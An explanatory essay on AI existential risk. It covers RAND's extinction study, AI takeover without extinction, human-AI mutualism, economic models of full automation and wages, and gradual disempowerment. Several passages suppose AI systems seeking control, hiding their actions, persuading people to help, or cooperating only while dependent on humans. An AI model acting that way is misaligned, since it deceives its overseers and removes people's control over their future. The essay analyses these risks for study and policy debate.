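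- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. Secret industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. Fix's objection concerns the last of these. Vermeer thinks it matters because society would collapse before everyone was dead, and killing the survivors would take further work.

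RAND's findings therefore support Fix in part, but not his figure of zero. The researchers tried to show that no one could describe a way for AI to cause human extinction, but they failed for two of the three methods. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain.

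Fix's argument also assumes that a system would avoid destroying what it depends on. Most goals give it a reason to, but viruses often kill the hosts they depend on. A system could likewise destroy people if it misjudged how long it would last without them, had a goal it could complete before it failed, or was obeying a person who wanted everyone dead.

### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that RAND studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, when it should have studied whether one could take control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once a system had that kind of control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing extinction.

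A reader objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that the reply should have named a way of causing it that RAND had missed. This is a fair defence of the study. Rotterdam is also a weaker example than it seems, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it. A system without soldiers or robots might threaten a city, but it would struggle to police one. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting.

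The distinction is sound, and it matters a great deal for Fix's argument, because a system that ruled people could keep them at work, while one that killed everyone would have to be self-sufficient or it would soon stop working. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes every important decision and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Such rule, if it became permanent, would count as an existential threat even if nobody died.

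Whether people would put up with a hostile system depends partly on how hard it is for them to refuse together. If engineers at every power station refused at once, they could stop such a system in an afternoon. But an engineer who refuses alone loses his job, or worse, and someone else keeps the station running. Human dictators have stayed in power for decades this way, even though, unlike an AI, they had to sleep and eventually died.

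### Whether dependence would lead to coexistence

A more hopeful view is that mutual dependence might prevent conflict between people and AI. Mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, can survive a large difference in power. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves wander among their young, although the wolves could easily kill them. The wolves leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which seem to be easier to catch near the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees, but look after them because they pollinate crops.

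An AI system that needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep those people healthy. It might also keep other people alive in case they became useful later. A more intelligent system could also find new ways to cooperate, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically make conflict more likely.

But mutualism protects only useful partners. Beekeepers look after honeybees, not insects in general, and Cotra guesses that an AI would need well under 1% of people. Being useful also wouldn't guarantee those people a say in what happens to them, just as honeybees don't decide where their hive goes.

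Mutualism can also end when one partner can get what it needs elsewhere. Beans and peas feed bacteria in their roots in exchange for nitrogen. When a farmer adds nitrogen fertiliser, the plants form fewer of the nodules where the bacteria live. General-purpose robots would similarly give AI an alternative to human labour, so how long the protection lasts depends on whether Cotra's estimate of ten years or Lee's of 50 is closer to the truth.

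Wolves and geladas can't plan for a time when they no longer need each other. An AI system that could plan might cooperate with people only while it depended on them, so its behaviour during those years would tell us little about what it would do afterwards. People could plan for this too, by keeping some essential jobs, such as restarting power stations, in human hands and by continuing to train people to make chips. This would cost money, and Cotra expects companies to race to automate every step of AI production as soon as they can.

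She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it still needs. A fall from tens of millions to a few thousand would be an important warning, because that is few enough people to bribe or coerce. She acknowledges that her current figure is a guess.

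## What full automation would do to human power

Governments and companies depend on people's work, as a hostile machine would at first, and this is one reason they consider what people want. If AI systems did all the work, that reason would disappear, and people could lose control of their future even if no machine were hostile.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it will weaken two kinds of influence people have over the economy, culture and the state. People exert the first kind deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. They have the second kind because others need them. A government that neglects its people's health and schooling collects less tax and has a weaker army, so even leaders who care only about power have a reason to provide healthcare and schooling.

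Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may live better than today but have less and less say. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. Nobody intends this outcome and no single system causes it, so testing AI systems one at a time would not prevent it.

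*Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) explains why the economic rewards for full automation would be large. The world's output doubles every 20 to 30 years, while its capacity to store and process data doubles every two or three. The faster growth hasn't spread to the whole economy because people still have to supervise the machines and make the decisions. Full automation would remove that limit, and output might then grow ten times as fast. Unless governments intervened, the returns would go to the shareholders of the first company to achieve it.

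In Growiec's extinction scenario, a misaligned AI seeks power. Once people contribute nothing to the economy and control no decisions, he writes, their survival depends on whether they are useful to the AI in charge. Part of this argument holds even without a misaligned AI, because people would depend on a small group of human owners in much the same way.

### Comparative advantage at 40 cents an hour

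Many economists find this too gloomy, because people can have paid work even when machines are better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 10 reports or do 5 repairs, while a person can write 1 report or do 2 repairs. The AI system gives up two reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should do the repairs. If customers want two repairs, the person can do both in an hour while the AI system writes 10 reports. If the AI system does the repairs instead, they take 24 minutes and leave it time for only 6 reports, and the person writes 1. That is three fewer reports in total, so the person has a useful job despite being worse at both tasks.

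However, the example assumes that the AI system's time is scarce. If anyone could rent as many of these systems as they liked for $1 an hour, a repair would cost 20 cents and a report 10 cents. Nobody would pay a person more than 20 cents for a repair, so the person would earn at most 40 cents an hour. Repairs would still be the better choice, because writing reports would pay at most 10 cents an hour.

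An hourly wage of 40 cents buys two repairs or four reports, which is at least as much as the person could have made alone in an hour. But it buys too little of the goods that AI doesn't make cheaper. Someone who needs $5 a day for food and rent would have to work twelve and a half hours a day. Horses faced a similar problem. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, but that work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

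### Whether the last human tasks keep wages high

A better reason for optimism is that some tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time. When a job involves several tasks, automating most of them can make the remaining ones more valuable. If a doctor spends 50 minutes on paperwork for every 10 minutes with a patient, an AI that does the paperwork lets her see six patients an hour instead of one. Her time becomes more valuable if enough patients want to see her. But if people want only twice as many appointments as before, a third of the doctors can do the work.

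Korinek and Suh (2024) model automation across the whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a steadily rising threshold, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of the automated ones can't simply replace the others. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, where they compete with the people already there. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which makes labour less scarce, outpaces investment in machines, which makes it more scarce.

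With the values they use in their simulations, and one unit of labour, the wage is

0.5 × (1 − Φ)² ÷ (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is the stock of machines and other capital. The wage can't fall below 0.5, which is what a unit of capital earns. Their simulations start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital. The table applies the formula to that amount of capital and to twice as much.

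| Tasks automated | Wage with 4.6 units of capital | Wage with 9.2 units |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 82% | 0.51 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If nobody adds capital, the wage has fallen by nearly two-thirds by the time 82% of tasks are automated, even though people still do the other 18%. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore don't protect wages if too many people have to share them. Doubling the capital keeps wages above their starting level until more than 82% of tasks are automated, but at full automation no amount of capital helps.

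Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before that point, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover in about the ninth year, when investment catches up.

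The hopeful first result no longer holds when Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. If that resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, even though machines never take over every task. But Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing after machines can do everything if people reserve enough jobs for themselves, such as those of priests and judges.

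Checking the machines' work might be another lasting job. Catalini and colleagues expect it to become the scarcest kind of work, but they also describe how experts could lose it. Experts produce training data for their own replacements when they write down how they judge an AI system's output.

### Wages capped by the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models the end of this process. He assumes that AI systems can do any work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He classes work as bottleneck work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, as with energy production. The rest is supplementary work, which might include hospitality and live performances.

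In the model, AI systems end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the shortage would hold back the whole economy. Comparative advantage doesn't require AI systems to leave some of this work entirely to people because, as Restrepo notes, it doesn't require both sides to specialise. A large country that trades with a small one may make both goods, and the large country's costs then set both prices. In the repair example, the abundant AI systems correspond to the large country.

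In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect Restrepo's model to a common argument that although people would be like ants to an AGI, it might still trade with us because its own time has other uses. The model supports the claim that such trade could continue, but it also limits what people could earn from it, because nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

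Output would keep growing while wages stayed below that limit, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo values a person's work at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ for 8 billion people. The AI data centres of late 2025 could power chips that perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. If AI could already do all work, computing would have to double about nine times on the low estimate, and about 19 times on the high one, to match the human contribution. Labour's share would then be at most half, and it would keep shrinking.

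Wages can become a smaller share of income without falling. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model can't fall below their level before AI. Suppose 1% of all workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to. Their work would be worth 1% of total wages before AI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them would raise the economy's output. But competitive markets in his model already maximize output, so they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

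The proof assumes that workers can take everything they need into the zone. A farmer needs land, and a company that wants it for solar panels may outbid him. Restrepo accepts this but answers that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a tenant farmer owns no land, so average income could rise while he went hungry.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion* that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines that do part of their work. Workers might therefore lose from further automation even if they gained from automation overall. They also warn that AI companies' shareholders could become powerful enough to change how the economy divides its income. Restrepo's assumption that workers are paid what their work is worth would then no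 longer hold.

They also think full automation could take a long time. In a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, people would remain worth employing for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Their evidence about AI's abilities is more dated. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which the best AI system scored 16% and the average person 62%, and suggest that matching people might take vastly more computing. AI systems have since made rapid progress on the test's successor, ARC-AGI-3.

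### How much risk the growth would be worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes everyone 10% richer each year but also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained. They should continue as long as

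growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of spending. Jones starts this value at 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra spending matters less to them than being alive to enjoy it, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

In Jones's model, how long people should keep using AI despite the risk of extinction depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money fades. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, they should continue for 40 years, by which point they would be 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, that the benefit fades faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI would lengthen their lives.

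People who lost power gradually would still be alive and able to spend the money. Jones's calculation could include this outcome only if it put a value on having a say in the future, which economists have no good way to measure.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

Companies are adopting AI steadily, but its effects on output and employment are still modest. The share of American firms that say they use AI, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting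 any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). These results suggest that writing code was not the main bottleneck in producing useful software.

The clearest warning concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They don't find a similar gap across the workforce. AI may not explain the whole gap among young workers, because technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Growiec cites an older finding that employment had tended to rise in the sectors most exposed to AI.

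These figures suggest that mass unemployment has not begun, but they are weak evidence about what full automation would do. Wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, so a few good years would do little to rule out a later collapse.

### From low wages to lost control

Poverty is probably the easier problem to solve. An economy that grows by 18% a year is ten times as large after 14 years. A tax of 10% on its output, shared equally among the same number of people, would give each person as much as the economy produces per person today. People could live well on this income without working, but they would depend on whoever paid it.

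Governments now depend on workers for money. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue, so a government that ruined its workers would lose most of its income. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil. Many such governments have given citizens little say because they didn't need to tax them. Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Its experience suggests that institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue if they are already strong.

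Governments also depend on people to use force for them. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated surveillance would need only a few loyal operators, or none if he controlled the machines directly.

Full automation could also weaken people's votes, even though nobody has to work to have one. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians try harder to please them than almost anyone else. Their votes count because officials, judges and soldiers respect election results, and most of those people expect to be pensioners one day. If AI systems did those jobs, the results would count only if the people who controlled the systems accepted them, or if the systems would obey only the election's winners.

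How worrying this is depends on why democracy spread. One explanation is that countries that educated their people and gave them a say built stronger economies and armies, so they outcompeted others. If so, automation would remove the pressure that made democracy succeed. If people won the vote mainly by persuading others that they deserved it, automation threatens democracy less.

Owning capital could replace wages as a source of both income and influence. But the poorer half of American households owns only about 1% of the shares that households hold, and many countries have no large AI companies to own or tax. Ownership also depends on courts to enforce it, so it offers little protection against whoever controls the courts.

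Even the owners might lose control if competition rewarded those who handed their decisions to AI. Suppose that one investment fund lets an AI system decide everything and grows by 10% a year, while another has humans make the decisions and grows by 7%. If they start out equal, the first is about four times as large as the second after 50 years. Its owners are rich, but they have kept their lead only by leaving the decisions to the AI.

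### What would have to fail

Low wages and greater inequality would not be an existential threat by themselves. For people to lose control of the future permanently, all of the following would have to happen:

- AI systems take over nearly all work, including the work of soldiers, police and officials.
- People fail to secure income, ownership and legal rights while others still need their work.
- Elections, courts and protests stop constraining those who run the AI systems.
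- This happens everywhere, or in a country strong enough to dominate the others.
- Nobody can reverse it later.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these failures would reinforce one another. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies would be reluctant to restrain them. The companies could also spend money to influence politics, and AI systems would produce much of what people read and watch. Voters might then find it hard even to agree that they were losing power.

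Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People organise when they are losing their jobs and influence, as they have before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it protects workers more strongly.

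Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to lose power smoothly. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and the British government used soldiers to suppress them. Peaceful resistance depends on bargaining power. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI, because the studios still needed writers. If a company no longer needs its workers, a strike puts no pressure on it, because it can operate without them and save their wages.

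Timing therefore matters a great deal. Jedlička argues persuasively that people act on what they expect, as when worried depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money. If people expect AI to take their jobs, they may organise years before it can, while a strike still hurts. But he also points out that many people will come to depend on AI companies for their livelihoods, which would give them reasons to side with those companies.

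People who resist full automation might do best to demand that certain jobs stay human. Reserving jobs for humans keeps wages up in Korinek and Suh's model, but the choice of jobs would matter more for power than for pay. A few thousand human judges and army officers might be able to stop a dictator, which even a million waiters could not do. Reserving such jobs would reduce output very little. However, an army with human officers might react more slowly than a rival's automated one, so each country would want assurance that the others were also keeping these jobs human.
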